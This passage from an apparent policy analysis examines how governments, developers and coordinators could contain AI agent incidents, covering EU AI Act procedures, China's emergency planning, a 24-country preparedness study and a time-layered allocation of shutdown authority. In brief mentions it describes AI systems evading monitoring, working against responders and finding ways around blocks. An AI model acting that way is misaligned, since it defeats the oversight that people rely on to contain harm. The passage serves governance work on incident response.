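Suppose the login firm is Dutch and its agent, which runs on an American model, locks out hospitals in the Netherlands, Belgium and Germany in January 2028. Assume also that the agent counts as high-risk, that the new requirements apply to it and that it breaks one of them. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 79* sets out the national procedure, and Article 81, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces, covers disputes between countries. The estimates below assume that the firm refuses to cooperate.

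| Step | Legal limit | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals remove the agent's administrator rights | None | Minutes to hours |
| The firm reports the incident | Two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Up to two days |
| The Dutch authority evaluates the agent | None | One to two weeks |
| The firm gets time to fix or withdraw it | 15 working days at most | Three weeks |
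| The Dutch authority bans it from the Dutch market | "Without undue delay" | A few days |
| Belgium, Germany, any other member state or the Commission may object | Three months after notification | Three months |
| If anyone objects, the Commission rules on the ban | Six months after notification | Six months |

On these estimates, the Dutch ban would come about five or six weeks after the incident. Other countries would have to follow it just over four months after the incident if nobody objected, or about seven months after the incident if somebody objected and the Commission upheld the ban.

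A determined authority could move much faster. The 15 working days are a maximum, so the authority could evaluate the agent in a day and give the firm a few hours to respond. Companies normally get at least ten working days to comment on a planned measure, but an authority can skip this step in an emergency. The Dutch ban would take effect at once, without waiting for the other countries. A firm that accepts an order must correct the agent everywhere in the EU, so one authority's order could protect all three countries.

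The procedure doesn't say which of the three authorities should lead. Each could start its own evaluation, and the firm might receive three different deadlines. If OpenAI had sold the agent itself, the AI Office could act for all three countries at once. A national authority would have to send a reasoned request asking it to act, and the AI Office could take up to four months to say whether it would. The AI Office could start much sooner on its own initiative, but it would have to notify the authorities in the countries concerned before restricting or withdrawing the agent.

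This procedure suits a defective product that stays on sale. It could permanently keep an unrepaired login agent out of hospitals, but on the first day of a failure the hospitals would depend on their own technicians and national cyber agencies.

### Emergency planning in China

China's central government can give orders to provinces because the country is not a federation. Under its general emergency law, a county government acts first, and if an incident affects more than one area, the next government above those areas takes charge. For a login failure in ten provinces, that would be the central government. The law sorts incidents into four levels, from ordinary to especially major, and divides emergency management into four phases: prevention, monitoring and warning, response, and recovery.

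The leadership began applying this system to AI in 2025. That February, a national emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for "mass monitoring and prevention". In April, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, that China should build systems for AI monitoring, early warning and emergency response. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* treats the February listing as evidence that the authorities take catastrophic AI risks seriously. The listing does show high-level attention, but it doesn't specify who may shut down a model.

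The national cybersecurity standards committee issued a more practical guide in September 2025. It tells providers of generative AI how to prepare for ten categories of security incident at four levels of severity, and recommends automatic monitoring of their models' inputs and outputs. The guide is not binding, but separate cybersecurity rules that took effect that November are binding and much stricter than their American equivalents. Operators of critical infrastructure must report all but the lowest level of incident within an hour, and most other network operators must do so within four hours.

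Chinese regulators know a good deal about the models on sale because providers must register services that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before release. *Frontier Safety Policies* nevertheless describes China's preparation for AI emergencies as underdeveloped, because existing rules mostly address illegal content and ordinary security problems. The paper proposes that developers commit in advance to safety measures for dangerous capabilities. This proposal deals mainly with prevention and monitoring, and the paper compares it to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

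China added rules on human-like chat services in April 2026 and guidance on AI agents in May, according to Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. Neither seems to be an emergency plan. That July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the chair of a conference there called for "necessary international crisis-management mechanisms", a phrase that doesn't specify what those would be. China needs such mechanisms as much as anyone, because its developers publish many of the best open-weight models.

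### How prepared 24 countries are

Zeng, who leads a Beijing AI safety institute, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led a study of 24 countries for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. Researchers used public records to place every country in one of five tiers for each of 22 capacities. The results below count the countries in the top two tiers.

| Capacity | Main requirements for the top two tiers | Countries |
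|---|---|---|
| Coordination between agencies | A coordinating body or regulator that has produced decisions, guidance or joint action | More than half |
| Emergency response | A plan covering AI; arrangements for coordination, recovery or review; and an exercise or real response since 2024 | About 10 |
| Cross-border warnings and exercises | A multinational exercise with an AI scenario since 2024, plus a sharing agreement or joint warning | 7 |
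| Incident reporting | An official channel, a legal duty to report and a record of handling an incident | 6 |
| Control of deployed AI | Rules that allow a suspension or withdrawal, and an actual restriction since 2024 | 5 |

Committees are therefore more common than tested emergency plans. Even the figure for emergency response may overstate how much countries have practiced, because a country that had handled one real incident could reach the top tiers without holding an exercise. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh do not count plans and exercises separately. At least seven countries have taken part in a multinational exercise, because the top tiers for cross-border work require it.

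The 13 high-income countries in the sample, including Australia, Germany, Japan and the United States, were generally better prepared than the other 11, which included Brazil, China and India. The study compares countries by income, not by constitution, so it can't show whether federations are less prepared. It also measures whether arrangements exist, not how fast they work.

The researchers relied on public information up to August 31, 2026, so they could have missed secret plans. This is a serious limitation because governments often classify emergency plans. A country that publishes a lot may look better prepared than one that publishes little. AI companies, including Baidu, Tencent and Huawei, also contributed to the report or commented on it, but outsiders can check individual judgments against the published criteria.

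### Whom a government could call

Existing international contacts are mostly between specialists. AI institutes from several countries test models together and compare methods through a shared network. National cyber emergency teams exchange warnings through FIRST, a worldwide association, and regional groups such as APCERT in the Asia-Pacific. A cybercrime treaty requires members to keep a contact available at all hours to help preserve evidence. Since 2024, a United Nations directory has listed more than a hundred countries' diplomatic and technical contacts for cyber incidents.

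An Ontario technician could use these channels to reach an American counterpart within an hour. The counterpart could pass on a warning but not order the Ohio firm to do anything. The AI institutes understand models better than the cyber teams do, but their network exists for research, including joint tests, and has no one on call overnight.

Exercises suggest that governments would struggle to build better arrangements during a crisis. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that, in simulated AI emergencies, international negotiations were too slow and governments depended on what the developer chose to tell them. They suggest using public funding and procurement to obtain more information. For example, a government that buys a developer's services could write an emergency contact and a duty to share logs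 into the contract.

### Agreements drafted before a crisis

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that governments should prepare agreements now and sign them when a crisis makes cooperation politically possible. Negotiators would settle the scope, main duties and wording in advance and leave harder questions, such as who pays, until later. The agreements would come in separate parts, so governments could activate only those that fit the crisis. For example, a part on AI-designed biological weapons could take effect without one on financial markets.

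The London policy institute's main precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits a group of gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. The United States had led work on a draft years earlier, so governments could agree fairly quickly once the politics changed. This is good evidence that having a draft ready saves negotiating time. But those gases do their damage over decades, whereas a fast AI incident would be over long before governments could agree on even a quick treaty.

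Other parts of the proposal would help sooner. Chatham House wants officials to set up private lines of communication and wants the network of AI institutes to host rapid-response teams, starting with countries that already share intelligence. It also wants national emergency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions and remain subject to the courts. International bodies could write procedures without waiting for a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI.

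For an incident like the one in Ontario, a very short agreement might be enough. Each government would name an office that answers at any hour, accept a standard message, and promise to contact the developer within an hour and report back. No government would have to accept another country's order or agree on a full list of unacceptable AI risks. The United States would still have to decide which office to name.

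Secrecy is a serious obstacle even between allies. Companies hold most of the information about their models and may not want foreign officials to see it. The American test for models with dangerous hacking abilities is classified, so US officials might be unable to tell Canada exactly why a model worried them.

Agreement is harder between rivals. Chatham House itself doubts that the United States and China will agree to much before a crisis. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and sees little reason to restrict them by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China objects to verification. Starting with allies avoids this problem but leaves out some of the most dangerous cases. For example, the participants in RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises who wanted China's help against uncontrolled agents would have needed a way to ask for it.

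Governments may also fear that using a shared channel would reveal weakness. A country that asks for help tells its rival that its hospitals are down and its own experts can't fix the problem. The rival could delay its answer or attack while defenders are busy. The country receiving the request also has reason to be suspicious, since a false alarm would be an easy way to get a competitor's best model shut down. It will want evidence, but providing it may reveal how the requesting country monitors its networks.

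The sender could reduce these risks by giving the developer only an account number, a server address and the time of the activity, which the developer could check against its own logs. This would reveal little about the victim's defenses and make a false alarm easier to detect. It would help much less with an open-weight model, because no developer would have logs of every copy's activity.

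## Which arrangement suits which AI agent incident

No country can command another during an AI incident, but a federation could put one national official in command of every incident within its borders. Supporters could argue that an agent's harm can spread faster than governments can negotiate, and that because it crosses state lines, a governor who thinks only of one state will do too little. They could add that one person decides faster than a group, and that a faster decision prevents more harm than the official's mistakes would cause.

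### Testing the case for one commander

Some incidents, such as the CrowdStrike outage, move too fast for negotiation. They would usually move too fast for a national official as well, because putting one person in charge speeds up only the decision, not detection or attribution. Speed is therefore a better reason to give authority in advance to people close to the agent than to give it to a single national official.

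Several decision-makers cause delay mainly when they all have to agree. Suppose each of ten governors has a 90 percent chance of approving a shutdown within an hour, independently of the others. The chance that all ten approve it within the hour is only 35 percent. But if two offices can each order the shutdown alone, and each has a 90 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one acts is 99 percent, compared with 90 percent for a single commander. Letting either office act alone also leads to more mistaken shutdowns. If each has a 5 percent chance of ordering a shutdown after a false alarm, the chance that at least one does so is almost 10 percent. With ten such offices, it is 40 percent.

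The best American precedent for fast national command comes from aviation. Ortega (2025) notes in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* that on September 11, 2001, the FAA shut down American airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. Air traffic controllers could already track most of the aircraft by radar and talk to their pilots. No agency can track or contact AI agents in this way. A single decision-maker without good information can be slow. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Pennsylvania's governor took about 56 hours to announce a partial evacuation.

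A mistake by a central authority also affects every state at once. Suppose 30 states must each decide whether to disconnect a hospital agent, and each has a 10 percent chance of deciding wrongly. A better-informed national official deciding for all of them has a 5 percent chance. On average, the official's errors affect 1.5 states and the states' own errors affect three, but one time in twenty the official is wrong in all 30. Ambulances can take some patients across the border if three states lock their hospitals out of their records, but may have nowhere to take them if all 30 do. The national official is the better choice if harm grows in proportion to the number of states affected, but may be the worse one if it grows faster.

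### What Oates's theorem implies for software

Economists have long studied when harm or benefit that crosses borders justifies a central decision. The best-known result is the decentralization theorem, which the American economist Wallace Oates published in 1972. It assumes that a service costs the same whether local or central government provides it, and that its benefits stay within each jurisdiction. Under those conditions, letting each jurisdiction choose its own level of service is at least as good as imposing any single level on all of them, because people in different places want different things.

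In *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, Oates (2002) suggests using the lowest level of government whose territory includes both the benefits and the costs. He calls this a guideline, not a firm principle.

This example uses invented numbers to show how spillovers change the result. Two states use the same faulty agent. Leaving it on in the first state costs that state $30 million an hour. The second state has no replacement, so turning the agent off there costs $10 million an hour. The second state's agent also does $s million of damage an hour in the first state, which the second state ignores.

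- If each state decides for itself, the first turns the agent off, the second leaves it on, and the total cost is s.
- If one national rule applies to both, the best rule is to turn the agent off everywhere, and the total cost is 10.

Local control is better when s is below 10, and the national rule is better when it is above 10. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) describes a more general model by the economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate that has the same kind of threshold.

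The comparison depends on a uniform national rule. An official who could treat the two states differently would match the better result at every value of s. Oates doubts that central governments can tailor policy well, because they lack local information and face political pressure to treat everyone equally.

Software changes this reasoning. A developer can often suspend an agent for one customer and leave it running for another, so a national order need not be uniform. Central action can also take much less effort, since one engineer can withdraw a hosted agent from 30 states about as easily as from one. Spillovers also have little to do with distance, since a hospital in Maine may share a vendor with one in Arizona but not with the one across the street. The people affected are then the vendor's customers, who may not match the population of any state.

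The information problem remains, and may be worse, because only the hospital knows whether its staff can work without the agent that afternoon. A national official would need that information before the incident, or would have to leave the choice to the hospital.

*Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) finds that a larger spillover can weaken the case for central control if local governments would provide more of a service than the central government would. This could apply to AI safety rules. If California requires more precautions from a developer than Congress would, people in other states benefit too.

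The pandemic provides some evidence on both sides. Agrawal and colleagues cite an estimate that copying the earliest and strictest states' policies nationwide could have prevented more than two-thirds of American deaths in the first wave. This would have required a federal government willing to do so. After considering the economic costs, which also vary by region, they favor central decisions tailored to each region. For a hosted agent, the equivalent would be a national order listing which customers to disconnect and which to leave connected.

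### Four ways to assign authority

The law could leave containment to developers without relying on their goodwill. It could require each developer to keep a tested shutdown procedure, name someone on every shift who may use it, and write down in advance when a run must stop. The developer could then act without waiting for an official to understand the problem. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) already gives the developer this role, but it is voluntary. Even under a legal duty, the developer would still judge its own evidence, as OpenAI's staff did on June 27.

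*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), a blog post from August, proposes a way to separate those jobs in a case where a model may have written a working exploit or evaded monitoring. Xiyue calls the proposal early-stage.

| Hours | Main task |
|---|---|
| 0–6 | The developer saves its logs, records which model versions were involved and pauses access where possible. |
| 6–24 | An independent evaluator checks the developer's preliminary account and can refer the matter to an authority able to require safeguards. |
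| 24–48 | Experts assess what happened and how it might spread. Officials decide what to do. |
| 48–72 | The public learns whether access is paused, who is investigating and when to expect an update. |

The developer can get to the evidence fastest but also has strong commercial reasons to settle on a reassuring explanation. Reports should therefore separate observations from inferences and record any disagreement among investigators. Xiyue thinks the expertise already exists, but that the developer, the evaluator, officials with power to act and the institutions that review them lack a trusted connection set up before an incident.

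This timetable could have helped with the June 27 alert, which came 12 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If OpenAI had treated the alert as an incident, an outside evaluator would have had time to question the advice to keep the run going. The timetable suits a fast attack less well, because if the developer declined to pause the model, officials would normally not decide until the second day, although the evaluator could refer the matter to them sooner.

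Ortega, of the safety group Apollo Research, puts a federal agency in the lead. Before releasing a frontier model, its developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that case. If the developer had claimed that the model could not help an amateur attack a power grid, evidence that someone had used it that way would count as an incident, even if no outage followed. The developer would have to notify the agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest.

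In Ortega's worked example, a developer discovers that someone has used its model to write deceptive emails to a grid company's employees. The developer blocks the attacker's access and calls the agency six hours after the discovery. The agency warns the grid company, helps protect its staff and passes the attacker's details to law enforcement. Twenty days after the report, the agency begins investigating how the attacker got past the model's safeguards, and then requires developers to test for the same weakness.

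The definition of an incident is the most useful part of this proposal because it includes near misses and makes developers do much of the sorting in advance. But it also gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega suggests the agency could prevent this by reviewing the cases before release. The agency's clearest binding powers, to demand access and require changes, apply after containment. It would perform or coordinate containment during an incident, but the proposal doesn't specify a power to order an unwilling developer to stop its model. The proposal also covers only publicly released models, so it would have missed the research model behind most of the July attack. A federal lead would be stronger if Congress combined this reporting system with one of the stop powers it is now considering.

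Supporters of shared state and federal power can point out that a second office is valuable when the first one fails. Mengesha adds in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that a good response needs regulators, infrastructure operators, AI developers and cloud companies, but no single body has authority over all of them. But shared power also brings more false alarms and a risk of contradictory orders. A partial remedy would be to let either government stop an agent but have a single office approve its restart.

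Economists also suggest that the federal government pay part of the cost of local services that benefit outsiders. It could, for example, help a hospital pay for a backup login system. But Agrawal and colleagues warn that local governments may do less to prevent disasters if they expect national relief afterward. Grants for preparation would therefore probably need to require recipients to prepare.

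The last option is a technical coordinator, staffed by engineers around the clock, with legal authority to instruct developers and cloud companies within set limits. It is modeled on the power grid's reliability coordinators. Simon argues on similar grounds for a designated coordinating authority, along with a common definition of a reportable incident, preserved evidence and clear terms for independent access to that evidence.

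Practitioners seem to want better coordination too. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts to rank possible improvements. Sharing threat and incident information ranked second for importance, and shared response playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness. However, some of the researchers work for AI security companies that could profit from the recommendations, and support for shared playbooks doesn't imply support for a body that can give orders. Such a body would also need public oversight, because its unelected engineers could shut down a business.

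### Five incidents

The table suggests how to answer the four questions for five kinds of incident. Most of the answers would require new rules.

| Incident | Who decides | On what trigger | How fast | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted agent attacks outside companies | The developer, or a coordinator if the developer refuses | The agent leaves its permitted network, or a victim's evidence matches the developer's logs | Minutes for the developer, hours for the coordinator | The coordinator, after checking the containment |
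| A faulty update reaches an agent in hospitals in 30 states | The vendor for the update, each hospital for its own systems | A set number of errors | Minutes | The vendor, with each hospital's consent |
| Criminals run open-weight agents on rented servers | Each cloud host and victim, with courts for wider searches | Evidence linking an account or server to an attack | Minutes per server, weeks for the whole campaign | The host or a judge |
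| Many firms' trading or purchasing agents amplify one another | The exchange or marketplace, automatically | A preset change in price or volume | Seconds | The exchange or marketplace |
| Psychological harm builds up slowly | A state or federal regulator | An abnormal rise in pooled reports | Weeks | The regulator or a court |

In the first incident, the developer is best placed to stop the agent because victims can only protect themselves. Responders probably have hours to act, judging by the attack on Hugging Face. The closest model is the power grid, where coordinators issue binding instructions. But no AI coordinator can see both the developer's logs and the victim's, and an agent may find a way around a block.

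*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), a framework for catastrophic incidents, treats an AI system that works against its responders as a separate problem. It recommends that responders tighten restrictions in planned steps and keep them in place until they have removed the threat, because lifting them sooner recreates the original danger. The July attack was far from catastrophic, but something similar happened on a small scale when OpenAI restarted its tests too soon. That is a good reason to have someone outside the company approve a restart.

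For the second incident, suppose an agent manages drug orders in hospitals across 30 states, and a new version starts canceling some of the orders. The vendor can restore the old version, and each hospital can disconnect the agent. They may have less than an hour before patients miss doses. The closest model is the cyber system, in which CrowdStrike withdrew its update without waiting to be told to.

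Recovery from a faulty agent update would differ from recovery after the CrowdStrike outage. Staff can see that a computer has crashed, but they may mistake an order the agent canceled for a doctor's decision, and restoring the old software doesn't bring the order back. The vendor therefore needs a log of every change its agent made. A staged release, like those CrowdStrike later adopted, would also limit the damage. If 600 hospitals use the agent and the vendor updates 12 of them a day early, a fault that appears within a day reaches only 2 percent of them.

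Oates's reasoning works well for decisions within each hospital. A hospital with trained staff and paper forms can disconnect the agent at once, while another may need to keep part of it running. The 30 governors have little to decide in the first hour, though they could help move patients later.

No single party can shut down the third incident. Criminals can download an open-weight model and rent servers under false names, so stopping them depends on the cloud hosts, the services that issue credentials and the victims. Each victim may have only an hour or two to respond, but the campaign could last for weeks. Zurier reports that current attack frameworks increase both the number of targets and the variety of routes attackers try. In December the FBI promoted a six-step program, Countershift, which aims partly to streamline reporting.

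Disease control is the closest model here, since responders have to find each outbreak separately. A host that finds one malicious account could share its payment details and server addresses so that other hosts could look for matches, much as health workers trace contacts. Unlike a virus, the criminals can read the warnings and move to a host in a country that ignores such warnings. Ortega leaves open-weight models outside the main proposal but raises the possibility of making their hosts report incidents. Host reporting seems more promising than sending an order to the model's developer.

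The fourth incident can happen even if every agent follows its instructions. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used pricing programs for the same textbook about flies. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at about 1.2706 times the first's. Each round multiplied the prices by about 1.268, and the higher price eventually passed $23 million. Starting from $100, reaching that price takes about 52 rounds, which would take over seven weeks at one round a day but less than a minute for agents that completed a round every second.

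Neither seller's rule would look dangerous if its program were tested alone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the general point that a company can apply every control to its own agents, but loses full authority once a customer or supplier brings another agent. The natural place for controls is then the exchange or marketplace where the agents interact.

The grid's automatic devices are the best model, and financial exchanges already use similar ones. On May 6, 2010, heavy automated selling drove American stock index futures down within minutes. A safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused the main contract for five seconds, and its price then began to recover. Many individual shares, which traded elsewhere without the same pause, kept falling, and exchanges later canceled thousands of trades.

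Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidental failures, because the harm tends to stop once the systems are disconnected. Circuit breakers work less well for purchasing agents, which may deal directly with hundreds of suppliers and have no common exchange. Each firm can cap its own agent's spending, but if all the caps take effect at once, suppliers could lose most of their orders.

In the fifth incident, a chatbot gradually worsens some users' mental health. The developer can change the model or limit long conversations, and it may have weeks or months to do so. Disease surveillance is the closest fit, because the problem may go unnoticed until someone combines reports from many places.

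Suppose 10 million people use the chatbot, about one in 10,000 normally has a crisis each month, and the rate rises by 20 percent. Nationally, crises rise from 1,000 to 1,200. Chance alone would typically move the total by about 32, so the increase is unmistakable. A state with 200,000 users would see 24 crises instead of the expected 20, but chance typically causes a difference of four or five, so the state would have no reason to suspect a problem.

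The health model fails here because no laboratory test can show that a chatbot caused a crisis, and the developer holds most of the relevant conversations, which users may have good reasons to keep private. Mengesha lists slow psychological harm among the problems for which developers' safety policies lack clear triggers and response plans. A regulator would first need an agreed baseline.

Once a national office has identified the pattern, however, it does not have to make every decision. One user's crisis seldom harms people in another state, and states may disagree about how far to restrict chatbots for adults. Oates's theorem favors local choice under these conditions. The incident therefore needs central detection, but the case for central command is weakest here.

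### Dividing authority by time

The five incidents suggest dividing authority partly by how much time there is to respond. The allocation below is inferred from these incidents and from the cyber, health and grid systems. No country has tested it for AI.

| Time since the alarm | Who acts | What they may do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Automatic limits | Suspend an agent's permissions or pause a market | Agreed signals, and checks that one limit doesn't set off others |
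| Minutes | Operators, including developers, cloud hosts and victims | Stop a run, restore an old version or disconnect a system | Legal protection for acting in good faith |
| Hours | A technical coordinator | Combine evidence, instruct companies and approve restarts | A body that can see several developers' records |
| Days | Governments and courts | Extend, narrow or lift restrictions, and order compensation | A named federal lead and prompt court review |

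Under this arrangement, each layer could reverse what the faster layer before it had done. A limit might suspend a hospital agent for 30 minutes, after which a technician would renew the suspension or let it lapse. A test run is safer staying off by default until someone approves a restart, since nobody depends on it. The arrangement could still fail when one layer hands off to the next. If three handoffs each work 90 percent of the time, independently, all three work only 73 percent of the time. Operators therefore need permission to keep containing an incident even if the coordinator never answers.

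Gruetzemacher divides responses by severity. For accidental failures, the response is automatic switches and human checkpoints in the lowest class, emergency shutdowns by regulators in the middle class, and shutdowns across several countries in the highest. Severity helps decide how drastic a measure to allow, but it is a poor guide to who should act first. A runaway purchasing loop may be minor and still need a response within seconds, while serious psychological harm can leave time for a hearing.

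Agreed signals may be the easiest missing piece to create, because companies could start with narrow ones such as disabled accounts, blocked connections or sudden price changes. Mengesha proposes a public registry of planned responses to hypothetical crises. Developers, cloud hosts, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file their triggers for acting, the actions they would take and the resources they had set aside. A public authority could then notice, for example, that a developer and a cloud host each expected the other to cut off an agent. Companies that failed to act when their own triggers were met might forfeit a bond.

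Experiments on climate cooperation give some support to setting triggers in advance. Mengesha notes that players stopped investing enough in prevention when they didn't know where the threshold for catastrophe was, even though they preferred to cooperate. Companies may still resist filing detailed plans, since these would limit their freedom to respond differently and could reveal weaknesses to attackers. Mengesha suggests restricting who can read the filings.

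Protecting engineers who stop a product in good faith requires legislation. Without it, an engineer who could stop a profitable product at 2 a.m. may hesitate for fear of being fired. The law could protect only those who follow an approved procedure, as with grid operators.

A body that can see information from several developers would be the hardest piece to build. It would hold trade secrets and possibly users' private data, which would make it an attractive target for spies. It could reduce that risk by collecting only minimal records until an incident justified asking for more. Somebody would also have to establish contacts between responders in advance, because an incident that lasts an hour would leave no time to do it. Mengesha and colleagues cite Chatham House's finding that responders to the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry attack and the COVID-19 pandemic built their networks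 while those crises were under way.
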